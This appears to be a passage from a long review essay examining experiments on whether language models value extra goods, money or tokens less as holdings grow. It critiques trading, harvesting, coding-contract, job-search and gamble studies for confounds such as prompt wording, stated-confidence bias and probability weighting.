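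Trades also changed over the rounds, with the median value of an exchange rising from 3.83 in the opening phase to 6.00 in the middle and 6.50 at the end. Agents' stocks and trust changed over the same period. An agent whose partners have cheated it may trade less with them, so it accumulates its speciality and runs short of other goods. It may also refuse offers from them that it would have accepted from someone else. A bad experience can therefore change both how much an agent holds and which offers it accepts, without either causing the other.

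Without any trade, each agent would finish with 155 units of its speciality and 5 of each other good, for a score of 195. Sharing everything equally among the three would give each agent 55 of each good and a score of 495, the highest possible average. In a later experiment with similar settings, agents given selfish instructions averaged about 300 points and agents given cooperative ones averaged 343. If the endowments and the number of rounds were the same, the two groups achieved 35% and 49% of the possible gain from trade. The agents evidently failed to propose, accept or honour many exchanges that would have raised their scores, so a refusal in this game is weak evidence that the good on offer was worth little.

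The experiment also doesn't test Homans' proposition as he framed it, which concerns what someone has recently received, whereas Wang and colleagues measured what agents currently held. An agent has a large stock of its speciality and has received it recently, so the game cannot separate the two effects. The study has no human baseline for the acceptance rates. Three graduate students played against language-model agents, but that part of the study examined how trade recovers after broken promises.

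### Models that ignore a falling reward

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models reliably account for a plentiful good being worth fewer points when they gather goods alone. It used two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model could harvest up to ten units, divided between two goods as it chose. The reward for each good was logarithmic, so each further unit earned less than the one before. The prompt stated that rewards would diminish as the total for a good increased, and after each step the model received its totals and rewards. The experiment consisted of ten trials of 100 steps each.

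An agent that maximised its reward would keep the totals level. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with splits such as 6 and 4 or 5 and 5, then moved to 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1. By the eleventh step it was putting all ten units into the first good. It never harvested the second again and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Under a logarithmic reward, the value of the next unit is inversely proportional to the total, as in Bernoulli's formula for wealth, so by the end another unit of the second good was worth about seven times as much as another unit of the first.

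The loss of reward was less dramatic. With starting totals of 110 and 120, and rewards equal to the change in the logarithm of each total, this run would have earned about three-quarters as much as an even split. The reward for the good the model kept choosing shrank, but the model never went back to the other good to compare their rewards, so only the rule in the prompt indicated that switching would earn more.

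In half of the design, Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence stating that balancing the totals was beneficial. GPT-4o mini still ended one trial with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other. Its harvest of the first good went 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and then stayed at 0. This looks much more like continuing a number sequence than judging what either good is worth. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest a similar explanation, self-imitation drift, in which the model predicts its next action from the pattern of its recent ones and stops following the instructions. The same model also repeated itself when harvesting a renewable stock of potatoes. It took two, three and four potatoes in rotation, even after the stock had reached its limit and the model could have taken more.

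Another of their explanations is that training encourages models to add rewards linearly. An agent that did this would treat the two goods as perfect substitutes and would lose nothing by putting everything into one of them. That could explain why nothing stopped the shift toward one good, but not why GPT-4o mini started with an even split and then moved away from it by exactly one unit a step. On this evidence, I would call the lopsided harvests artefacts rather than signs of constant or increasing marginal utility.

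Pihlakas and Kuriakose also ran a task in which the model had to keep a bodily quantity near a target, despite random disturbances, by choosing how much to eat. Too much was harmful, so each unit above the target had negative value. Both models mostly managed this with one quantity, so they could stop consuming when more would be harmful. With two independent quantities, they often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased its consumption of one resource by five units at nearly every step until it was consuming 325 units at a time. It finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100.

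These runs show that such failures happen but not how often, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose them as illustrations and did not report aggregate scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the models frequently neglected one good without the balancing hint, and that the hint improved performance notably. They also report that a model that had tipped into maximising one quantity usually did not recover. Some trials went well to the end. In one with the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 splits and finished with a fairly even 659 and 571.

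The hint's effect is relevant to the trading game because every agent there had a similar instruction. The comparison is imprecise, since the game's three agents used a different, larger model and negotiated with partners instead of harvesting alone. But if one sentence about balance can noticeably change how models treat goods with falling rewards, the "ABC Balance Priority" could explain a good part of the decline that Wang and colleagues found. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a further test with goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes. Its payoffs would resemble those for sets in the trading game, and running it with and without the hint would better show how much the instruction matters.

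### Chips with a constant value

The scoring rule would be less of a problem in a game where the points per unit never fall. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such a game to compare 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, in games with two, three or four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. These values don't change as a player collects more chips, so the thirtieth blue chip adds as much to the player's total as the first.

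The three players take turns proposing swaps of chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine proposals in all. The other two players decide whether to accept each proposal, and if both do, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. At the end, each player receives the increase in the total value of their chips, or nothing if the total has fallen. People played only with other people, and each model played only with copies of itself.

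Qian and colleagues found that the language models "accept most offers". A strong tendency to accept could hide diminishing utility. If a model accepts 98% of offers when it holds few chips, a fall in value that lowers its log odds of accepting by 1 would reduce acceptance only to about 95%. The same fall would take a model from 50% to about 27%. Acceptance that stays high as holdings grow is therefore poor evidence that value has stayed constant, unless some offers are bad enough that the model might refuse them.

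The offers in these games were often very good. In the three-colour game, the proposals that GPT-4o players accepted gave an average of 1.77 chips for each chip requested, and the ones they rejected gave 0.92. Among people, accepted proposals gave 1.04 and rejected ones 0.84. GPT-4o proposers earned an average of $0.44 from an accepted trade, and human proposers earned $1.21. The models' readiness to accept may have little to do with a bias towards saying yes, since they were receiving generous offers from copies of themselves and rejected worse offers more often.

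When a model received an offer, the prompt also included its own valuations and holdings and the amount by which the trade would change its total wealth. To maximise its payout on that trade, the model needed only to check whether that amount was positive. People saw a projected total too, so the comparison between models and people is fair. But a model could make a sensible choice without considering its holdings, which limits the game as a test of the law of diminishing marginal utility.

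The models were less reliable when they had to work out a trade's value themselves. The prompt for proposers forbade trades that would lose them money, but in the two-colour game Gemini 1.5 Pro's accepted proposals lost the proposer about $0.31 on average. Gemini had probably miscalculated or given up too much to reach agreement, so these trades aren't evidence that it valued the chips it asked for above their worth in the game. A researcher who inferred values from its proposals would get the wrong ones.

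Qian and colleagues also wrote a program with the rules built in that inferred the other players' valuations from the trades they accepted. The program accepts any trade that would raise the total value of its chips, so its utility is linear by construction. In the three-colour game, groups of these programs achieved 80% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 62% for GPT-4o, 59% for people and 42% for Gemini.

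Those programs would make a good control for an analysis like Wang and colleagues'. A researcher could sort every offer by how many chips of that colour the recipient already held, and compare the acceptance rates of GPT-4o and the linear program. The program's rate might well fall as its holdings grew, because players collect the colours they value, and their partners may start to ask for more in exchange for the chips they have left. If GPT-4o's rate fell by the same amount, the same causes could explain it. If it fell more steeply, even among offers matched for the change in wealth and the turn, that would suggest the model was placing less value on additional chips that were still worth just as much.

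All of these models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at balancing goods and at working out what a trade is worth, which would make their choices easier to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' game, it would also make their choices more like those of a linear maximiser, which makes no arithmetic errors and has no diminishing utility of its own but would still refuse the abundant goods.

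## Offers of paid work as an agent's earnings rise

Fixed-fee contracts avoid the main weakness of the barter game, because the eighth dollar adds as much to an agent's total as the first. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models nine coding contracts in turn. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it did not. Declining cost nothing. Each contract was therefore a gamble on the model's own ability, so unlike swaps, these choices could show whether the model's utility for money curves.

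For each offer, the model stated its chance of solving the task, from 0% to 100%, and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had succeeded. The whole record stayed in its prompt, along with its total profit so far.

Barkan and colleagues used 271 Python problems from BigCodeBench that every model in their original group had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They arranged these in sequences of nine, covering all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems. A model that accepted every task would break even on average, as would one that declined every task.

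An agent that values every dollar equally should accept any offer with a chance of success above 50%, however much it has earned. It might accept slightly worse odds early on to learn what it can do, but it has no reason to require better odds. The models did require better odds, judging by the chances of success they stated. Barkan and colleagues used these choices to calculate a utility function for each model and found that every model was risk-averse at every level of profit, which in expected-utility theory means that money had diminishing marginal utility.

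### From a threshold to a utility curve

Let w be the model's profit so far, and let p be the stated chance of success at which it switches from declining to accepting. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by w and chose the p for each group that classified the most decisions correctly. At that threshold the model should be indifferent between taking the contract and keeping what it has:

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

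Splitting u(w) on the right into p·u(w) + (1 − p)·u(w) and rearranging gives

p·[u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p)·[u(w) − u(w − 1)].

The next dollar is therefore worth (1 − p)/p times as much as the last one. We can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 without changing any choice, then work outwards in both directions. Suppose that p is 0.6 at every level of profit, so that each dollar is worth two-thirds as much as the one before:

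| Profit so far | Utility | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| −$2 | −3.75 | 2.25 |
| −$1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| $0 | 0 | 1 |
| $1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| $2 | 1.667 | 0.444 |
| $3 | 2.111 | 0.296 |

The last column follows the law of diminishing marginal utility even though this agent behaves the same way at every level of profit. It would accept the same contracts with $5 as with nothing. The curve bends only because the threshold is above 50%. Real models came fairly close to this case, since Barkan and colleagues report that risk aversion was roughly constant for most of them at profits of −$2 and above.

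Some curves with diminishing marginal utility give a threshold that changes with the agent's holdings. An agent with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would need a 63% chance of success to risk $1 when it had $2, but only 52.5% when it had $10. A threshold that fell as the agent grew richer would at least show that its holdings affected its choices. We would expect a constant threshold from an agent whose marginal utility falls by the same proportion with every dollar, but also from one that ignores its earnings and applies a fixed rule.

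### Refusing to risk two dollars for any prize

If the threshold stays at 0.6, each further dollar adds two-thirds as much utility as the one before. The steps 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on add up to 3, so no amount of money can raise the agent's utility above 3. Losing $2 lowers its utility to −3.75. An even chance of losing $2 or winning a billion therefore has an average utility of less than ½(3 − 3.75), or −0.375, and the agent refuses it. Yet it would accept an even chance of losing $1 or winning $2. To risk $10, it would need a chance of winning above 98%, however large the prize.

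In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, the economist Matthew Rabin (2000) used this kind of calculation against the standard explanation of people's caution. He considers someone who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, whatever their wealth. In expected-utility theory, the 11 dollars they might gain must be worth no more in total than the 10 they might lose, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. They would also refuse the bet if they were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar must shrink by another factor of 10/11, and so on. Once they are $1,000 richer, a dollar is worth little more than 1% of what it was. This person must turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning any sum, however large, which almost nobody would do. Rabin concluded that people's dislike of modest risks has nothing to do with diminishing marginal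 utility of wealth.

The billion-dollar example assumes that the threshold stays at 0.6 for fortunes far larger than any model earned, but profits at the time of an offer could range only from −$8 to $8. Rabin also showed that a weaker form of the conclusion holds even when we know a person's choices only within a limited range. Suppose our agent's threshold is 0.6 from −$8 to $8, and every dollar beyond the ninth is worth as much as the ninth. Starting from zero, it would still refuse an even chance of losing $2 or winning $30.

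The choices implied by Rabin's examples look so absurd partly because people's wealth is usually much larger than the stakes. One could argue that a language model has no savings outside the prompt, so $8 might count as a fortune to it. Even then, it would be surprising if a model instructed to maximise profit refused to risk $2 for an even chance of $1 billion, and this would be easy to check.

Rabin's preferred explanation for people's choices is loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. It would also fit the choices about contracts. If a model judged each contract separately and gave a $1 loss 1.5 times the weight of a $1 gain, its threshold would be 60%, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. If its value for gains and losses were otherwise linear, it would accept an even chance of losing $2 or winning anything above $3. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter,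 2006) summarises a reply to Rabin by the economists Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that his problem affects utility of wealth but not utility of income. Barkan and colleagues calculated utility over accumulated profit, so the problem applies to their curves. A utility function that started again from zero with every contract would avoid this problem, but it would no longer describe how the value of a dollar changes with the agent's holdings.

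### What a stated 60% is worth

All of these calculations assume that the models' stated chances of success are accurate, but every model was overconfident. Their average predicted success rates were still above 50% at the ninth contract, although they could not do half of the tasks. If the contracts that a model rates at 60% succeed half the time, its stated threshold of 60% is really a threshold of 50%, which is risk-neutral. With 0.5 in the equation instead of 0.6, every dollar is worth the same to the model.

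The prompt could also have raised the threshold. It included the goal of maximising profit, but also the instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". Few people would call themselves confident at 51%. The prompt also included warnings that some contracts were very challenging and that failing at an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. A model with linear utility that followed these instructions would decline contracts at 55%, and the resulting curve would be an artefact of the wording.

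Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated chance may differ from the "true confidence" that guides its decision. They defend using the stated chance by showing that it predicts decisions well. A threshold on the stated chance for each level of profit classified nearly all decisions correctly, and the resulting utility functions all rose with profit, as a rational agent's should. They conclude that the models were approximately rational given their stated chances, and that those stated chances were probably reliable.

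This is decent evidence that the stated confidence is related to the decision, but it doesn't establish what the number means. A model could have accurate internal estimates, accept whenever they exceed 50%, and report every estimate ten points too high. Its stated confidence would predict every decision perfectly, yet the calculation would attribute risk aversion to an agent that has none. The rising utility functions add no evidence, because (1 − p)/p is positive for any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, so the method cannot produce a falling curve.

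The accuracy of the thresholds is also less impressive than it looks. Barkan and colleagues averaged it over levels of profit, and some levels have very few decisions. Only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight solvable tasks, so a model could hardly ever reach a profit of $8. If a level has only one decision, some threshold will always classify it correctly, and if it has two, some threshold will usually classify both correctly. For a model that accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero is right 95% of the time.

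The model wrote its stated chance just before its decision, in the same reply, so it may have chosen a number to suit a decision it was already going to make. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes something similar in GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model to abstain below a given level of confidence, the confidence they measured reflected its decision to answer or abstain, not a belief it held before deciding. GPT-4o was also much more cautious than instructed. When told to abstain below about 46% confidence, it still abstained half the time at 80% confidence.

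The profits are some evidence that the models' caution did not come from risk aversion. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as the sequence went on, and by the fifth it accepted only about 50%, though its stated chances of success had fallen only a little. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence of high risk aversion. But its profit per contract rose, and they attribute the increase to its lower acceptance rate, because it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The contracts it stopped accepting must therefore have been ones it would have failed more often than not. An agent with linear utility and accurate beliefs would have declined them too.

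The experiment's records could settle much of this. Either all of the models could solve a given task or none could, so a researcher can tell how a declined contract would probably have turned out. If contracts near a model's threshold succeeded about 50% of the time, the model was risk-neutral with respect to the true odds. If they succeeded 60% of the time, it was giving up profit to avoid losses, and diminishing utility would be one possible reason.

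### Earnings that come with a history

Profit in this experiment is also tied to experience. A model that is $3 down has failed at least three times, and those failures are in its prompt. This makes it hard to interpret the one change with wealth that Barkan and colleagues report, which is that most models were less risk-averse when their profit was below −$2. The researchers consider this suggestive of a weak form of prospect theory, an account of choice in which people who face losses tend to gamble.

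A change in how the model reports its chances would also make its utility curve look flatter. Suppose that a model with no losses accepts a certain kind of task and rates its chances at 70%. After several failures it rates the same task at 60%, and still accepts it. Its measured threshold has fallen from 70% to 60%, so the calculation gives a flatter utility curve, even though only its rating of the task has changed. There is also a selection effect, because a model can fall far below zero only by accepting many contracts. Its prompt then contains a long series of its own acceptances, and it may simply continue the pattern, as the models that harvested two goods in *BioBlue* seemed to do.

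The models also had to answer without hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before estimating its chance of solving it. Newer models that can think before deciding might use thresholds closer to the neutral one, or state their chances of success more accurately.

### Whether the threshold follows the stakes

Every contract had the same payoffs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the threshold depended on them. If success paid $1 and failure cost $2, an agent with linear utility would need a 67% chance of success to accept. An agent that merely declined whenever it was unsure would keep the same threshold whatever the payoffs.

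Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. Models could answer a question or abstain. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost λ points for a mistake and got nothing for abstaining. An agent with linear utility should answer when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered nearly every question across that range of penalties. For example, on a very difficult set of questions with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%. It should have abstained on most of them, but its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

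A sensible utility function can't explain a confidence threshold that stays the same whatever the stakes. If an agent answered whenever its confidence was above 60%, regardless of the penalty, the indifference equation would imply that losing 0.1 points and losing 100 points were equally bad, each 1.5 times as bad as gaining one point is good. The models Barkan and colleagues tested were much more willing to decline, perhaps because of the caution in the prompt. But the difference may also come from the models or the tasks, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding had almost no effect.

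Bargaining experiments show a similar insensitivity in some models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, offered twelve models fixed shares of 100 points, ranging from 10 to 50. A player who rejects an offer usually gets nothing, but in an altered version of the game they got 40 points, so a player who wanted points should have accepted only offers above 40. One model set its threshold for accepting offers there. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. The acceptance rate alone would not have distinguished these cases.

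### Accepting and rejecting jobs

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Federal Reserve system and Stanford, found accept-or-reject choices much harder to fit to a stable preference. Eight open-weight models played an unemployed worker who receives a benefit b each day, along with a job offer at a randomly drawn wage. The worker can take the job and earn that wage every day for life, or keep the benefit and wait for the next offer. The worker has a small chance of dying each day, and the prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income.

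The best strategy is to accept any wage above a certain level, the reservation wage r. It depends on the discount factor β, the weight that the worker gives to tomorrow's income relative to today's (with the risk of death included):

r = b + [β/(1 − β)] × (the average amount by which the next offer exceeds r, counting lower offers as zero).

Suppose the benefit is $100 and offers of $120 and $200 are equally likely. The reservation wage is $112 if β is 0.2, $133 if it is 0.5 and $167 if it is 0.8. More patient workers hold out for higher wages, but even the least patient should never accept less than the benefit.

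Nearly all the models accepted some offers below the benefit. Cook and colleagues therefore allowed for occasional errors and checked whether each set of choices had a recognisable switching point. To pass, the choices had to fit a switching point better than a single acceptance rate, acceptance had to be higher above that point than below it, and fewer than half the choices on each side could be wrong. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, nearly always passed. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost everything and rarely passed. The versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning did worse than the ordinary version.

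Some switching points did not yield a usable discount factor, often because they were below the benefit. The regressions for Gemma 3 include 1,080 switching points but only 874 discount factors, and those for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus include 618 and 273. The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, and a person with discount factors in that range would be extraordinarily impatient. At 0.8 a day, $1,000 received in thirty days is worth about $1.24 today. Estimates for the same model and wording also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

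A discount factor that reflects a stable preference should not depend much on how the problem is described or how large the benefit is. Describing the problem as a job search rather than the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. Phi 4's estimate also fell as the benefit rose. Cook and colleagues suggest that some of the effect of wording comes from prior knowledge, because many models recognised the job search as a well-known economic problem. None of the models clearly lowered its reservation wage when the daily risk of death increased, although the risks may have been too small to matter.

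The results differ from those for the coding contracts partly because the job-search test is easier to fail. Barkan and colleagues could fit a separate threshold at each level of profit, and any threshold between 0 and 1 gave them an acceptable utility function. In the job search, no discount factor fits a reservation wage below the benefit. A model could therefore behave the same way in both tests but look rational in the contract test and irrational in the job-search test.

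Each method also attributes all of a model's caution to a single cause. The contracts involve no waiting, so Barkan and colleagues attribute a high threshold to diminishing marginal utility. Cook and colleagues assume that utility is linear and attribute early acceptance to impatience. But in the example above, a worker with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.5 would accept any wage over $126, compared with $133 for a worker with linear utility and the same discount factor. A researcher who assumed linear utility would therefore estimate the first worker's discount factor at 0.41. Researchers cannot use the job search to separate the two causes by observing how choices change with wealth, because the worker has no savings and is no richer on the tenth day than on the first.

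## Choices between sure amounts and gambles

With the coding contracts, every utility curve depended on the model's estimate of its chance of success. Researchers can avoid this by stating the odds in the prompt. They offer the model a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and look for the gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount the model values as much as the gamble.

### Measuring a certainty equivalent

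Researchers usually use a price list, a series of choices between the same gamble and increasing sure amounts. If an agent prefers an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing to a sure 7, but prefers a sure 8 to the gamble, its certainty equivalent is between 7 and 8 tokens. When answers vary from run to run, researchers fit a logistic curve to the share of runs in which the model takes the sure amount, and use the amount where the curve crosses 50% as the certainty equivalent. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, applied this method to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They usually presented each choice separately so that the model could not use the rest of the list as a guide.

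To infer marginal utility from a certainty equivalent, we have to assume a shape for the utility curve. Economists most often assume constant relative risk aversion, where the utility of wealth x is u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log x when γ is 1. The marginal utility of a dollar is then x^(−γ), so doubling an agent's wealth divides the value of its next dollar by 2^γ. That dollar is worth the same as before if γ is 0, half as much if γ is 1 (Bernoulli's case), and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

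An even chance of receiving 0.5E or 1.5E has an average payoff of E. For an agent with logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is 0.866E, as it was for the player with 100 ducats who staked 50, so the agent would give up 13% of the average payoff to avoid the risk. For an agent with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, it is 2/(1/(0.5E) + 1/(1.5E)), or 0.75E, so the agent would give up 25%. If the agent has no other wealth, it gives up the same percentage whether E is $10 or $10 million, which is why economists call this constant relative risk aversion.

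### Small gambles

In one test, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They repeated each choice 50 times and used a fitted curve to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model would choose the gamble half the time. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but a score of about 9.5 means risk neutrality in this test. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens, and if it takes the sure 10 but gambles when offered 9, the fitted curve crosses 50% at 9.5.

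An agent whose true certainty equivalent was 9.2 would give the same answers, so the list could miss a discount of up to 10%. Even so, the answers are consistent with only slight curvature. If the agent had no other tokens, a coefficient of just 0.13 would lower its certainty equivalent to 9, and logarithmic utility would make it take any sure amount, however small, because the gamble could leave it with nothing.

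Risk-neutral choices are in one way more informative than cautious ones, because caution has several possible causes. A model that maximises its average number of tokens shows neither diminishing marginal utility nor a dislike of risk, unless rising marginal utility exactly offsets that dislike. But the model may simply be doing arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models usually calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Most older models also calculated it correctly, but were more likely to let details of the scenario override it. A model that treats every prompt as an arithmetic problem will appear to have linear utility, regardless of what it would give up for tokens in another setting.

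This trend reverses an earlier one that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that among models from 2023 and 2024, the larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and departed further from expected utility.

### Larger stakes

Mikaelson and colleagues then used the gamble worked out above, with E running from $10 to $10 million. The sure amounts were 2.5% of E apart. The prompt gave the gamble's expected value, asked for reasoning before the answer and did not mention any other wealth. Six models took part, and four of them accepted larger discounts as the stakes rose. The coefficients below are those that an agent with no other wealth would need to accept the same discounts:

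| Model | Discount at $10 | Implied coefficient | Discount at $10 million | Implied coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

At the top of the range, Gemini and Opus were a little more cautious than an agent with logarithmic utility, and Sonnet was close to an agent with a coefficient of 2. No single coefficient fits any of the four models across the whole range, at least if they treat the prize as their total wealth.

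Background wealth could explain a rising discount. If an agent with logarithmic utility already has W dollars, its certainty equivalent for the gamble is √((W + 0.5E)(W + 1.5E)) − W. When W is $100,000, its discount is about 0.001% for an E of $10, 1% for $10,000, 6% for $100,000 and 13% for $10 million. The agent is almost risk-neutral about small gambles because they hardly change its wealth. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rises in a similar way. An agent with $100,000 and a coefficient of 0.6 would match the model's discounts at both ends of the range, which are close to zero at $10 and 8% at $10 million.

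The other three models are harder to explain this way, because they were already cautious at $10. An agent with logarithmic utility would accept a 5% discount on a $10 gamble only if its wealth were about $15. Its discount would then rise to 11% when E was $100 and 13% when E was $1,000, and hardly change after that, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive increase as the stakes rose. Assuming more wealth leads to the problem that Rabin identified. An agent with $100,000 would need a coefficient of about 4,000 to accept the 5% discount, and it would then refuse an even chance of losing $18 or winning any sum, however large. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that adding noise to the model, so that choices are partly random, still leads to similarly implausible predictions.

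Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the rise. In experiments with real payoffs, people gave up a larger share of a gamble's value as stakes grew, and models may reproduce this pattern from their training text. Or post-training may have made them more careful when a decision has larger consequences. A model could show either behavior without having a stable valuation of money.

The remaining two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality at every stake, but neither was reliably neutral in other tests. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered bare dollar gambles with expected values from $4 to $200, Llama valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $123. In the gambles with the widest spread, Qwen chose even the smallest sure amount on the list over the gamble. The two models' apparent neutrality may have depended on the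 prompt, perhaps because it stated the expected value.

### Disliking risk itself

An agent can turn down gambles even if it values every dollar equally. In rank-dependent utility, a theory that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, an agent may give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities would justify. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) gives the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays a high prize with probability p and a low prize otherwise:

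u⁻¹( w(p)·u(high) + [1 − w(p)]·u(low) ),

where w(p) is the weight on the high prize. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p.

If utility is linear and an even chance of the better prize gets a weight of 0.366, the gamble between 0.5E and 1.5E is worth 0.5E + 0.366E, or 0.866E, the same as under logarithmic utility. A weight of 0.25 gives 0.75E, the same as a coefficient of 2. Some philosophers defend a theory of this form, risk-weighted expected utility, because they think how much someone wants a prize is separate from how much risk they will tolerate to get it. The theory represents diminishing marginal utility with the utility function u and dislike of risk with the weighting function w. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) therefore warns that certainty equivalents do not isolate either function.

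Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate curved utility from probability weighting. They used only even odds, so they could not trace how a model's decision weights change with probability. But their bare dollar gambles had different spreads, and spread should affect choices differently under the two explanations. With linear utility and a fixed weight, the amount an agent gives up to avoid a gamble is proportional to the gap between the prizes. With a smooth utility curve and no weighting, that amount grows roughly with the square of the gap, at least for small gambles.

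Two results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provide a test. Both gambles have an average payoff of $200, and each explanation has one free number, which we can set to match the first gamble:

| | $170 or $230 | $0 or $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's certainty equivalent | $191 | $137 |
| Constant relative risk aversion, any background wealth | $191 | $32 at most |
| Linear utility with a weight of 0.346 on the better prize | $191 | $138 |

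The fixed weight predicts the second result almost exactly, while the utility curve misses it by more than $100. The estimates are not very precise because Mikaelson and colleagues accepted intervals as wide as a quarter of the gap between the prizes. However, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 shows much the same pattern at these stakes. Most of these two models' caution looks like a dislike of risk, or a rule of thumb with the same effect.

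The same reasoning helps explain Claude Opus 5's caution at small stakes. Its 5% discount on the $10 gamble corresponds to a weight of 0.45, which predicts a certainty equivalent of 9 for an even chance of 20 or nothing. The model's certainty equivalent was 9.1 in the version played with tokens. The closest prediction from constant relative risk aversion, with any background wealth, is about 8.0.

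But a fixed weight can't explain why the discount grew to 15% at $10 million, because it predicts the same percentage discount at every stake if the shape of the gamble stays the same. Diminishing marginal utility could explain the growth, but so could a weight that falls when the stakes are high. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest candidate for diminishing marginal utility, because it showed almost no risk aversion in small gambles and became cautious only when the prizes were large enough to matter to someone with ordinary wealth.

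Researchers can also estimate the utility function and the probability weighting function together. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, did so for the older GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They found that neither model distorted probabilities for gains, but GPT-4 Turbo did for losses. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) separates the two functions in reasoning models. One of its methods for steering a model towards fear changed the probability weights so much that even a likely prize had little effect on the model's choices. An experimenter who fitted only a utility curve to those choices would have concluded that the model's marginal utility for money had fallen sharply.

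### Choosing for someone else

The value of a token also depends on who will receive it. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the gamble of 20 tokens or nothing but instructed the model to choose for itself, for a person or for another AI system. Certainty equivalents for six of the nine models were:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
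| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. The models were asked to estimate what the recipient would prefer. People tend to be risk-averse, so a lower figure for a person may be an accurate prediction of that person's preferences rather than evidence that the model values extra tokens less when a person receives them. The models could also have been predicting a person's preferences in the dollar gambles. The prompt described the money as the model's own, but a model trained as an assistant may answer as it would for a user.

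Giving the tokens a purpose usually made models more cautious. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51 tokens when more tokens meant extra processor cores for it, and by 1.06 when tokens determined how strongly its later responses would be steered towards helpful behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these changes. The prompts did not specify how many cores a token would provide or how much each core would help. If Opus assumed that the tenth extra core would speed it up less than the first, the fall for cores would reflect derived diminishing value rather than a change in its attitude to tokens.

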